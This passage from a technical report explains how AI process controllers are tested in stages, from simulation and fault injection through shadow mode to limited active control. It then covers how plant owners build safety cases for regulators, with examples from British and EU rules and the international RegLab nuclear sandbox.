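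Each run gets a score based on how often the controller broke a limit, how bad the worst cases were and how long recovery took. A run scoring below 0.8 fails. Jang and colleagues call a controller unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the expected operating conditions, of which 70% are normal and 30% stressed. To save time, the procedure concentrates its runs on conditions that the plant is likely to meet and that bring the controller close to failing. It needed 152 runs per controller, about half as many as comparable methods.

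The procedure then approves the controller, rejects it or abstains, in which case a conventional controller runs the plant. It approved or rejected 88.6% of controllers. Of those it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the 14 alternatives.

Halving the number of bad approvals is useful, but 4.4% still means 44 unsafe controllers in every 1,000 approved, and even a "safe" one may fail in one condition out of 20. The procedure also formally guarantees that the chance of approving an unsafe controller is at most 10%, provided the new controller comes from the same population as the 500 used for calibration. An engineer who trains 50 controllers and submits the best one breaks that assumption. The procedure is therefore reasonable for deciding which controllers should go on to hardware tests, but not for deciding which should run a plant.

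### Real control hardware with a simulated plant

The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real AI computer, supervisor and controllers exchange signals with a simulated plant. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes an industrial controller that regulates the water level in a steam generator while a training-grade simulator represents the rest of a nuclear plant. The researchers built this setup to study cyberattacks, but it is also useful for commissioning because it shows how real devices and communication protocols behave. ISO/IEC recommends running the same scenarios in pure simulation and on the hardware. If the results differ, the cause is probably in the hardware or its connections.

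The most important result is the latency of the complete chain. *MDRC* (2026) reports about 38 milliseconds for a system that repairs faulty sensor data for traffic signals, or 3.8% of the one-second control interval. The researchers added two delays they had measured separately, so the figure can leave out time spent in queues that form only when the parts run together.

This stage can't show how the real process behaves, because the valves, pipes and chemistry are still simulated.

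### Timing faults to inject

Real hardware with a simulated plant is the best place to cause faults on purpose, because it gives real timing without putting a real reactor at risk. The table shows six tests for the cooled reactor.

| Fault | How to inject it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Make the AI's answer arrive after 8 seconds, then after 20 | The AI keeps control the first time, and the ten-second watchdog triggers a fallback the second time |
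| Lost data | Drop one temperature message, then a full minute of them | The log records both gaps, and the long one triggers a fallback |
| Frozen data | Repeat the last temperature with its old time stamp, then with new ones | The AI's computer rejects the old reading, and the supervisor detects the second fault with its own sensor |
| Overload | Flood the network with alarms while the AI closes the valve | The correction still takes no more than three minutes |
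| Failed switch | Block the command that hands control to the conventional controller | An alarm reports the failure, and the trip acts at 100°C |
| Unresponsive operator | Leave every alarm unanswered | The plant reaches a safe state without help |

The second frozen-data test matters because a stuck instrument can keep sending the same wrong value with correct, up-to-date time stamps. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) lists other sensor faults to try, including a constant offset, a weakened signal, single spikes and delayed entries. The benchmark separates the faults that developers may use in training from those in the final test. Plant engineers should do the same, or they will only learn whether the AI can handle faults it was trained on.

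Small faults should have small effects. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI* describes a test in which engineers deliberately dropped one data packet in the DIII-D simulator. The software marked 2 of 1,717 batches of data as invalid and did not fill the gap with estimates. The controller did not need to fall back, because newer valid results arrived before its next reading. A longer gap would have made the data too old, and the controller would have held its last command or gone idle, depending on the setting.

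Engineers should take four measurements in these tests:

- worst-case latency, measured across the whole chain and under the heaviest load
- time to detect, from the injection of the fault until the supervisor reacts
- time to recover, from the injection until the process is back in its normal range
- false fallbacks, counted in runs without any fault.

Recovering from a fault takes longer than correcting it. In the reactor, the temperature stops rising after three minutes, at 89°C, and takes another three minutes to return to 80°C even with the cooling valve fully open. Reports should give the slowest result as well as the average, and should count a fault that the supervisor never detected as a failure instead of leaving it out.

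Real hardware can't run faster than real time. If each injection takes ten minutes, injecting each of six faults 300 times takes 300 hours, or just under two weeks of continuous testing. Engineers should also test combinations of faults, such as a frozen sensor during an alarm flood. The six faults form 15 possible pairs.

### Silent running beside the live plant

During silent running, often called shadow mode, the AI receives live data and calculates commands, but the software only records them. This shows whether the data connections work, whether the commands arrive on time, and whether the plant enters states missing from the training data.

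Ali and colleagues have run a controller silently on 104 hotel cooling units since September 2026. Each round of decisions took less than 0.2 seconds, well within the five-minute cycle. The trial also found problems, which do little harm during silent running. On one type of unit, which the controller had not trained on, its commands jumped between extremes. The fans on these units were off in 23% of cycles, although the historical data showed them as always on. The team could not yet judge energy use because an energy meter was broken.

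Silent running can't show how the plant would react to the AI, because the plant never receives the AI's commands. The next state of the plant depends on its present state x and the command u that it actually receives:

next state = f(x, u)

In silent running, the existing controller always sets the control signal u, and the AI's output is only logged. Suppose the existing controller holds the reactor at 80°C by keeping the cooling valve half open, while the AI would open it only 30%. The log shows the same disagreement every minute, at a constant 80°C. If the AI were in control and kept the valve at 30%, the reactor would heat by 1.2°C a minute and reach 86°C after five minutes. The log can't show whether the AI would open the valve further as the temperature rose, because the AI's output never affected the recorded temperatures.

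A model built from the plant's records may not solve the problem. In a hotel, the existing controller opens the cooling valve when a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms occur together in the data. On some units, Ali and colleagues' first model reproduced this correlation instead of the valve's cooling effect. In the model, valve opening and energy use also moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) likewise warns that the predictions of its model, trained on observed plant data, are learned associations, and recommends using them only to screen options that an operator then reviews.

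Ali and colleagues conclude that replayed data can show that their controller is fit to take control, but only an active trial can show that it outperforms the existing one.

### Advice to operators

When the AI starts to give advice, some of its commands reach the plant for the first time. Operators carry out the proposals that look sensible and reject the strange ones, so this stage only shows how the plant responds to the sensible-looking ones. The commands also reach the plant later than they would if the AI controlled it directly, so removing the operator may make a stable loop unstable or an unstable loop stable.

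Operators' rejections of an AI controller need investigation, because the AI may be wrong or may be right in an unfamiliar way. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes learned controllers for polymer production lines in automotive factories. At one site, operators overrode 23% of the controllers that had passed every accuracy and stability test, though the sample was only 15. The company, Liveline Technologies, now bases half of a controller's final score on how closely it follows the operators' usual settings.

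Deducting points for settings that no operator would choose makes the controllers more acceptable but limits what they can improve, since a better setting can lose points too. It could also make the acceptance rate misleading, because operators will approve of an AI that copies them, even when it copies their mistakes.

### Active control within narrow, then wider limits

Active control is the first stage that tests how the AI responds to conditions it has created. The owner can begin on weekdays in steady weather, with extra staff present and narrow limits on the AI's commands. If the AI may move the reactor's cooling valve only between 40% and 60% open, its worst command heats the reactor by 0.6°C a minute. An operator who hears the alarm at 86°C then has more than 20 minutes to prevent a trip, which is more than twice the ten-minute allowance.

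Good results within these limits do not show that the AI will perform well within wider ones. If the AI is allowed to close the valve further, the reactor can reach temperatures the AI has never controlled, so each change needs its own trial. Engineers should widen one limit at a time, so that they know what caused any new problem. In the reactor, a minimum opening of one-third still leaves the operator about 12 minutes to respond. Below that, the plant soon depends on automatic protection.

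A trial also has to last long enough to measure the benefit. Ali and colleagues calculate that a four-week trial at their second hotel would measure a 10% energy saving only to within about half its value, at 68% confidence. Measuring a 5% saving with the same relative precision would take about four months.

The hotel system automatically moves a unit from silent running to active control after at least five hours if the predicted rate of comfort violations is below 40%, and moves it back if the measured rate reaches 60%. Such loose limits may be tolerable when the result is an overly warm hotel room, but a chemical plant needs far stricter limits and a person to approve each move to active control.

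### Why tests cannot prove very low failure rates

Suppose an AI fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without such a failure is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the test must be so long that an AI with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one failure per million hours, the required test time T is about 3 million hours, or some 340 years on one plant. If the AI fails once during the test, T rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 540 years.

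| Time without a failure | Failure rate it rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One month | One every 10 days or more often |
| One year | One every 4 months or more often |
| Four years | One every 16 months or more often |
| 34 years | One every 11 years or more often |
| 342 years | One every 114 years or more often |

The four-year row roughly matches the record of the Yokkaichi column. The 34-year row corresponds to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the lowest rate that HSE lets an owner claim for an ordinary control system.

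Twenty identical plants could collect 3 million operating hours in 17 years if they all ran the same version of the AI under similar conditions. Simulation is faster: Ali and colleagues replayed 60 days of hotel data in two and a half days, 24 times faster than real time, and a large computing centre could run thousands of simulations at once. But 3 million simulated hours only show that the AI rarely fails in the simulator. If a condition that the simulator models incorrectly occurs in the plant once every ten years, the real failure rate could be more than ten times the target.

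The same formula applies to repeated trials, with runs instead of hours. The 3,000 simulated runs in the first table show that fewer than one run in 1,000 would trip, and 300 successful injections show that the protection fails less than 1% of the time. Both results hold only for the mix of conditions and faults that the engineers chose.

Bye contrasts 94% correct answers with nuclear failure rates near one in a million, and these two levels of reliability take very different amounts of testing to demonstrate. Forty-nine correct answers in a row show, with 95% confidence, that a model is right at least 94% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it is wrong less than once in a million answers takes about 3 million correct answers in a row. A supplier's test of a few thousand questions is far too small to support a claim of nuclear-level reliability, even if the model answers every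 question correctly.

### Relying on the surrounding system

The usual reply is that the AI can be less reliable if, as Bye suggests, the safety claim rests on the traditional systems around it. Suppose the target is one accident per million hours and the trip fails once in 100 demands. The AI can then cause one demand every 10,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 failure-free hours, or 3.4 years, compared with 342 years without the trip. An independent supervisor that stops nine out of ten dangerous errors would reduce the time to about four months.

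These shorter times depend on the layers failing independently. Suppose one in 20 of the AI's dangerous failures comes from a sensor fault that also disables the trip. The trip then fails in about 6% of the demands that the AI causes, instead of 1%, and accidents are six times as frequent as planned. The AI and the trip would each pass separate tests despite this problem. To find it, engineers have to inject the shared fault into the whole system, which they can do only if somebody has thought of it. Bye asks whether AI will bring hidden links and common-cause failures that nobody considers now, and testing cannot settle that in advance.

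### Drift and changed equipment

An AI that passed every stage can become less accurate when the plant changes. ISO/IEC gives a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage as one example of data drift. If the reactor's new temperature sensor reads 2°C too low, the AI will hold the reactor at 82°C while the display shows 80°C. The owner should therefore treat even a like-for-like sensor replacement as a change to the AI, and return the AI to silent running until engineers have compared the new sensor's readings with the old one's.

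In concept drift, the correct response to the same inputs changes. A new catalyst might make the reaction produce more heat, so that a half-open valve no longer holds the reactor at 80°C. Each reading may still look normal, so a monitor that only compares inputs with the training data could miss the change. Checking whether the plant responds as expected is more likely to catch it.

Drift may not set off any alarm. In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025), a learned controller tuned a particle accelerator overnight. At one setting, beam losses rose gradually but never enough to trigger the interlocks, so an owner who monitored only the interlocks would have missed the rise. About 30 minutes of retraining the next day brought the losses back to almost zero.

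Gu and colleagues report that their company manages more than 200 pairs of models. In each pair, one model simulates the process and the other controls it. Software checks for drift every week and starts an average of 3.2 retraining cycles per product per quarter. Equipment or process changes prompt 68% of these cycles and declining performance prompts the other 32%, so maintenance records are at least as important a trigger as statistical tests. These are the company's own figures, from a single industry.

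### Updates, withdrawal and logs

In Gu and colleagues' factories, only 78% of retrained models pass tests on past production data, and a PID controller is always ready to take over. At that pass rate, each product gets at most ten new models a year, and each model runs for about 880 hours before it is replaced. Even if a model runs that long without failing, this only rules out failure rates of one every 12 days or higher. The owner can't simply add up the hours from different versions, because an update may introduce a new fault.

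Each update should go through the simulations, the fault injections and a period of silent running again, with any past incidents added to the scenarios. A small update may need only days of silent running, while one that changes the inputs or widens the limits should go through every stage again. The owner should keep the previous version ready to reinstall only while it still matches the plant, because after a sensor change the old model may be worse than the faulty new one.

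CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. A fallback may last only minutes, whereas withdrawal keeps the AI off until engineers have found the cause and repeated the relevant tests. For the reactor, the owner might withdraw the AI after any trip it causes, after a second fallback in a month, or if its weekly average temperature error reaches double the value measured during commissioning. The temperature criterion can detect slow drift that never triggers a fallback.

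Engineers need good logs to apply these rules. Each record should contain the time, the inputs, the AI's command, the command the valve received, the model version, the limits in force and any action by the supervisor or operator. CISA and its partners add that the AI should have its own identity in the log, separate from those of people and other machines. At one record a minute, the reactor would produce about half a million records a year, which is very little data. After an incident, engineers can feed the recorded inputs to a new version of the model and see what it would have commanded. Like silent running, this can't show how the plant would have responded.

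### Learning during operation

ISO/IEC restricts learning to the development stage at every usage level except D. An AI that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. The reactor's controller is at level C because its errors can cause demands on the safety system, so it has to stay fixed between approved updates.

Trial-and-error learning adds another danger, because the AI has to try commands whose effects it doesn't know. In the reactor, it might try closing the cooling valve.

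Ali and colleagues chose a compromise for their second controller, which is still in silent running. It stays fixed during the day. At night, a separate program trains a candidate on recorded data, scores it on data from Sundays left out of the training, and can install it automatically. The controller never experiments on the building, and the team can restore an old version by copying a file. They also measure how far its commands have moved from those of the original controller, which can reveal a slow change too small to notice from one night to the next.

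In a plant with a safety system, though, this would still be hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC's restriction, because the training continues long after development has ended. The plant could have a different controller every morning, and none would have more than a day of operating experience. A plant at level C could use the same nightly training to prepare candidate controllers and install one only after it had passed the tests for an update.

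## Making the safety case to a regulator

A regulator who sees that a plant passed its tests must still decide whether they were the right tests. The plant's owner justifies the choice of tests in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use. The consultancy NCC Group (2026) says that offshore operators' current duty to submit a safety case originated in Lord Cullen's report on the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people.

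British nuclear sites need safety cases too, and the larger chemical sites must send the authorities a similar document called a safety report. In both industries the law mostly sets a goal and leaves the method to the owner, who must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

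A safety case usually consists of claims, the evidence for each claim, and an argument that connects the two. For example, an owner might claim that the reactor's supervisor corrects a wrong command within three minutes. The evidence would be a set of fault injections, and the argument would be the reasons for believing that those injections represent the worst conditions the plant will meet.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) applies this structure to AI with three main claims: the owner has defined the requirements well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. The first claim is routine for most conventional software but often the hardest of the three for AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a research report for ONR, points out that engineers tend to use AI where nobody can write down the correct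 output for every input, since otherwise a conventional program would be enough. The training data, including any mistakes in it, then serves as the specification.

A plant controller is easier to specify than most AI. Engineers may not know the best valve opening for every combination of weather and feed, but they can say which openings are dangerous at a given temperature. The owner can therefore write complete requirements for safe behaviour and let the AI look for efficient behaviour within them.

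Britain's nuclear industry justifies computer-based safety equipment in two parts. "Production excellence" means showing that the developers followed good practice at every step. "Independent confidence-building measures" are checks by people outside the development team. According to Adelard, both are harder to do for AI. Engineers can't trace a requirement to particular numbers in a neural network, and retraining the network to correct one error can introduce others. Independent testers can't assume that the network behaves sensibly between two inputs they have tried. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software, but that it could still be justified if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable.

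### A case for the cooled reactor

Suppose the owner of the cooled reactor claims that, with the AI controlling the cooling valve, the temperature will reach the unsafe 110°C less than once in 1,000 years. The owner might support this claim with five smaller ones.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: a correction takes no more than three minutes | The worst-case delays of all the steps add up to three minutes | Fault injections on the real control hardware under the heaviest load |
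| Limits: the AI can't close the valve below one-third | A separate device enforces the limit, whatever the AI commands | Inspection of the device, and attempts to command smaller openings |
| Fallback: the conventional controller takes over if the AI fails | The supervisor has its own sensor, logic and power supply | Injected failures, including loss of the AI's computer |
| Override: an operator can stop the AI in time | At the fastest heating the limit allows, 12 minutes pass between the alarm and the last useful moment to act | Timed simulator sessions with every crew |
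| Change: the other claims stay true | Engineers repeat the relevant tests after any change to the model, sensors or process | Change records and the log of supervisor interventions |

The owner then has to show that these claims together meet the 1,000-year target. If the trip fails once in 100 demands, the plant can have no more than one demand every ten years in total. If faults unrelated to the AI, such as a failed coolant pump, cause one demand every 20 years, the AI may cause no more than one every 20 years.

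Showing that the AI alone meets the target would take 60 years of running without a failure. Analysis can't replace that running time, because no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, as CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state in their 2024 paper. The owner therefore assumes, pessimistically, that the AI makes three dangerous errors a year, and relies on the supervisor to stop them. If 300 fault injections show that the supervisor fails less than 1% of the time, the AI causes at most 0.03 demands a year, or one every 33 years, which seems to meet the target.

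A British inspector could still reject the figure. The AI and its supervisor both belong to the ordinary control system, and HSE does not let an owner claim a dangerous failure rate below about one in 11 years for that system, however good the tests. Using that limit and adding the other faults gives 0.14 demands a year and an accident about once in 730 years, which misses the target. The owner could build the supervisor to the standard of a safety system, or improve the trip. With a trip that fails once in 200 demands, the average time between accidents rises to about 1,450 years. These calculations leave out the operator's ability to intervene, so the override remains as extra margin.

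The weakest assumption in the safety case is that the trip fails independently of everything before it. If one in 20 of the control system's demands on the trip comes from a fault that also disables it, as in the earlier testing example, accidents become about seven times as frequent, at roughly one in 200 years, even with the better trip. More testing of the AI would not change that rate. The useful evidence is wiring diagrams, maintenance procedures that keep one technician from miscalibrating both sensors on the same day, and a review by people whose job is to find shared causes of failure.

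### The RegLab exercise

Nuclear regulators have rehearsed a safety case of this kind in RegLab, for a less demanding AI system that only monitors. RegLab is a regulatory "sandbox", in which regulators and companies work through a proposal together before anyone applies for permission. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency runs it with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body. The project runs from March 2025 to September 2027 (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*).

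About 30 people met in Toronto on 23 and 24 October 2025 for the first in-person workshop, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI in nuclear operations*. They included regulators, plant licensees, vendors and technologists from Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States. They considered a hypothetical AI that monitors live data from many sensors and flags behaviour outside the plant's normal pattern. It would be used to detect faults early, track how the plant's risk changes, schedule maintenance by risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

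The participants wrote a mock case for this system covering safety, security, safeguards (controls against the diversion of nuclear material) and environmental protection, and examined it over two workshops. Nuclear News reported the results in April 2026. The group saw potential for earlier detection, wider safety margins and lower costs, but found the system still hard to justify technically.

Data was one of the two main difficulties. A nuclear plant has plenty of it, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* stresses that the data must also be of high quality, well managed and representative of the conditions the AI will face. Participants suggested independent verification of the data, records that let an auditor trace each item to its origin, and tight boundaries to stop the AI from working in conditions outside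 its training. Ten years of records from a plant that ran steadily at full power would not be representative, because they would contain hardly any start-ups and perhaps no serious faults.

The other difficulty was explainability, the ability to show why an AI produced a given output. Participants wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a form that people can measure and audit. But they concluded that explainability alone is not enough where a failure would have serious safety consequences, and that such uses still need several independent layers of protection. For the fourth purpose, running closer to the limits, they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. Options included checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, and using the AI only as a second opinion alongside conventional analysis.

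The exercise is valuable because regulators from several countries and the companies they regulate reached the same conclusion about explanations before any supplier had a product to defend. It did not approve any system, and it produced no measurements because the AI was hypothetical.

Participants also raised a legal question about live monitoring, which could give a regulator the same view of the plant as its operators. If a regulator could see a deviation and did nothing, people might hold the regulator partly responsible, and legal duties that now rest on the owner could shift.

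### What an explanation can prove

The group's conclusion makes sense because an explanation can make a possible error easy to detect without showing how often the monitor is right. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in the cooled reactor, and its explanation is that the temperature rose while the cooling valve was half open. An engineer can check both facts and should agree that something is wrong, because a half-open valve normally holds the temperature steady.

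When the monitor misses a fault, it gives no explanation, because it has raised no alarm to explain. This matters most when the owner uses the monitor to justify a smaller margin. If the reactor runs at 86°C instead of 80°C because the owner expects the monitor to catch any problem early, safety depends on whether the absence of an alarm means there is no fault. Only tests with known faults, and protection that works without the monitor, can support the claim that the higher temperature is safe.

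An explanation may also be wrong. Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, but Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report for ONR, asks whether this text shows the real basis of a decision or only gives people a record they can follow. Adelard says that defining explainability for nuclear operations still needs research. Until there is a definition, a supplier who promises "explainable AI" and an inspector who asks for it may mean different things. In the medical experiment described earlier, biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not significantly reduce that harm.

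Explanations are more useful to engineers before installation. If a review of 200 alarms showed that the monitor was relying on the time of day, because night shifts ran the plant differently, the engineers could retrain it. In a safety case, such a review is good evidence that somebody looked for mistakes, but it can't replace a measured rate of missed faults.

### What binds and what only advises

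Most of the published material on AI that an owner might consult when preparing a case has no legal force. The binding rules mostly predate modern AI and apply whatever technology controls the plant. For example, American reactor owners must comply with the regulations of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and British ones must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The NRC spent more than a year checking its regulations and over 500 regulatory guides against possible uses of AI. It reported in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient, though some areas might need clarification.

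The 2024 paper by the American, British and Canadian regulators (US NRC, UK ONR and CNSC), which supplied the four-region chart, does not bind any of them. They expect each regulator to make its own assessment, so one may refuse an AI system that another has accepted. The December 2025 principles from CISA and its eight partner agencies are also advisory, but a buyer can make them binding by writing them into a contract.

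IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Both are voluntary, but regulators commonly treat them as good practice, so an owner who departs from them needs a good reason. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at all but the lowest of its four integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which defines the usage levels A to D, is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will be able to set requirements, but following them will still be voluntary.

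The European Union has gone furthest in writing binding rules for AI itself. Its AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running certain infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This could cover AI in a power station, but chemical production is not on the list. The act's preamble describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, which might exclude an AI that runs the process from day to day. However, the act's general definition is wider and includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so a supplier would be unwise to assume that such an AI is exempt.

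The act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Owners must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the act sets no minimum time for the override. A stop button on the cooled reactor might meet the wording even if the crew had less than three minutes to notice the problem and press it, so the owner still has to do the timing calculation.

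The act's original text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. An owner should check the amended text before relying on either date.

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers machines such as pumps and compressors, and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That phrase more clearly describes an AI that keeps learning in service than one that stays fixed after training. The regulation exempts machinery for nuclear installations if compliance might undermine nuclear safety.

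| Document | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NRC regulations | Binding on American nuclear licensees | In force; judged generally sufficient for AI in 2024 |
| ALARP duty | Binding in Britain | In force for any technology |
| ONR's safety assessment principles | Guidance for inspectors | Final version of the revision expected in December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding in the EU | Originally due in August 2026; postponement proposed in 2025 |
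| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Voluntary, but widely treated as good practice | IEC 61511 is still the 2016 edition, amended in 2017 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Voluntary once published | In draft; comments on part three closed in April 2026 |
| Three nuclear regulators' paper | Neither requirements nor guidance | Published in September 2024 |
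| Principles from CISA and its partners | Advice | Published in December 2025 |
| RegLab report | Findings of an exercise | Published in 2026 |

### What British regulators said in 2026

From September 2025 to March 2026, British regulators ran a sandbox on applications that were closer to real products than RegLab's. According to ONR (2026), more than 20 people from ten organisations took part. They studied AI that inspects X-ray images of welds and AI that identifies and sorts nuclear waste. ONR found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation, but said that this was not a formal regulatory position and that acceptance would depend on the detailed design.

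Neither system controls a reactor, and both use models that stay fixed after training, so the finding transfers only partly to an active controller. The weld inspector must be shown, with 95% confidence, to detect 90% of significant defects. It could meet that requirement by correctly identifying 29 defective welds in a row, but the equivalent demonstration for the controller in the reactor example would take 60 years.

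The waste-sorting proposal shows how much a safety case can depend on the equipment around the AI. The current manual process sends no items to the wrong place, while the AI detects about 80% of the items it should. A conventional gamma-ray detector then checks the items the AI picks out. As described, this check catches wrong picks but not items the AI misses, so the safety case would have to address the missed items, about 20%, in another way.

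ONR also says that owners can deal with early uncertainty by starting with strict controls around the AI and relaxing some of them once experience shows they are unnecessary. The plant's design has to allow for this from the outset. ONR warns that legal responsibility stays with the owner even when a contractor supplies the AI. Suppliers may want to keep their training data and methods secret, so the owner needs to agree access to the evidence before signing the contract.

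In its route map, Adelard recommends that regulators develop and test their methods on systems with limited control before fully autonomous ones. AI should be used first where the rest of the plant can best contain its failures. Under Adelard's suggested timetable, the first low-integrity AI systems would be accepted within one to five years, and critical ones, such as AI in control rooms, would be justifiable in three to ten. Adelard considers the nuclear industry still early in the first phase, which is research into the gaps. None of these documents permits an AI to control a reactor.

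The political pressure is to adopt AI faster. In March 2026 the British government accepted all 47 recommendations of a review of nuclear regulation, including one for a programme to increase the use of digital technology and AI.

### Unchanged requirements or new rules

People disagree about whether the existing requirements are enough to judge AI by or whether AI needs its own rules, but hardly anyone proposes allowing a plant with AI to have more accidents than one without.

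ONR argued in 2024 that Britain's goal-setting system already suits AI, provided owners can justify what they do. Its requirements concern harm, and an overheated reactor is equally dangerous whether a neural network or a PID controller closed the valve. Detailed rules take years to write, and AI changes faster than that. After the 2025–26 sandbox, ONR concluded that a goal-setting system can accommodate new technology better than a rules-based one, because rules-based legislation and standards need time to mature. The proposed delay to the EU's rules for high-risk AI fits this argument.

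One argument for new rules is that a goal is only useful if people know what evidence would meet it. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes British regulators as finding little established good practice to use as a benchmark for AI. Existing standards rely on engineers being able to trace each requirement through the design and find faults by inspection, which they can't do with a neural network. Adelard considers AI standards too immature to provide a solid foundation, and notes that the many published lists of AI principles contain very little about how to apply them. Without more specific rules, two inspectors could reach opposite decisions on the same controller, and a supplier would not know which tests to run.

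These arguments are mostly about different things, so one can accept both. The rules of evidence need to change because the old evidence isn't available for AI, but there is no reason to change the limit on how often a plant may cause harm. Several of the regulators' own projects have led to similar proposals. RegLab's participants recommended working groups to write guidance on validation, the boundaries of AI use and the handling of remaining risk. Adelard suggests adding the role of data to ONR's principles. Binding rules on technical detail seem premature while nobody can say how to measure an AI component's failure rate, since legislators would have to guess at the right test.

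An owner who wants to install a controller before such guidance exists can use the gap analysis that CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe. The owner lists the standards that would apply to a conventional system in the same position, marks the parts that AI can't satisfy, and finds another way to manage the risk in each gap. For the cooled reactor, IEC 61511 covers the trip completely, and also the supervisor if the owner builds it as a safety system. The gaps are the AI's training data, its behaviour between tested conditions, and its updates. Before the first test, the owner would do well to agree with the regulator on what evidence will count for each gap.
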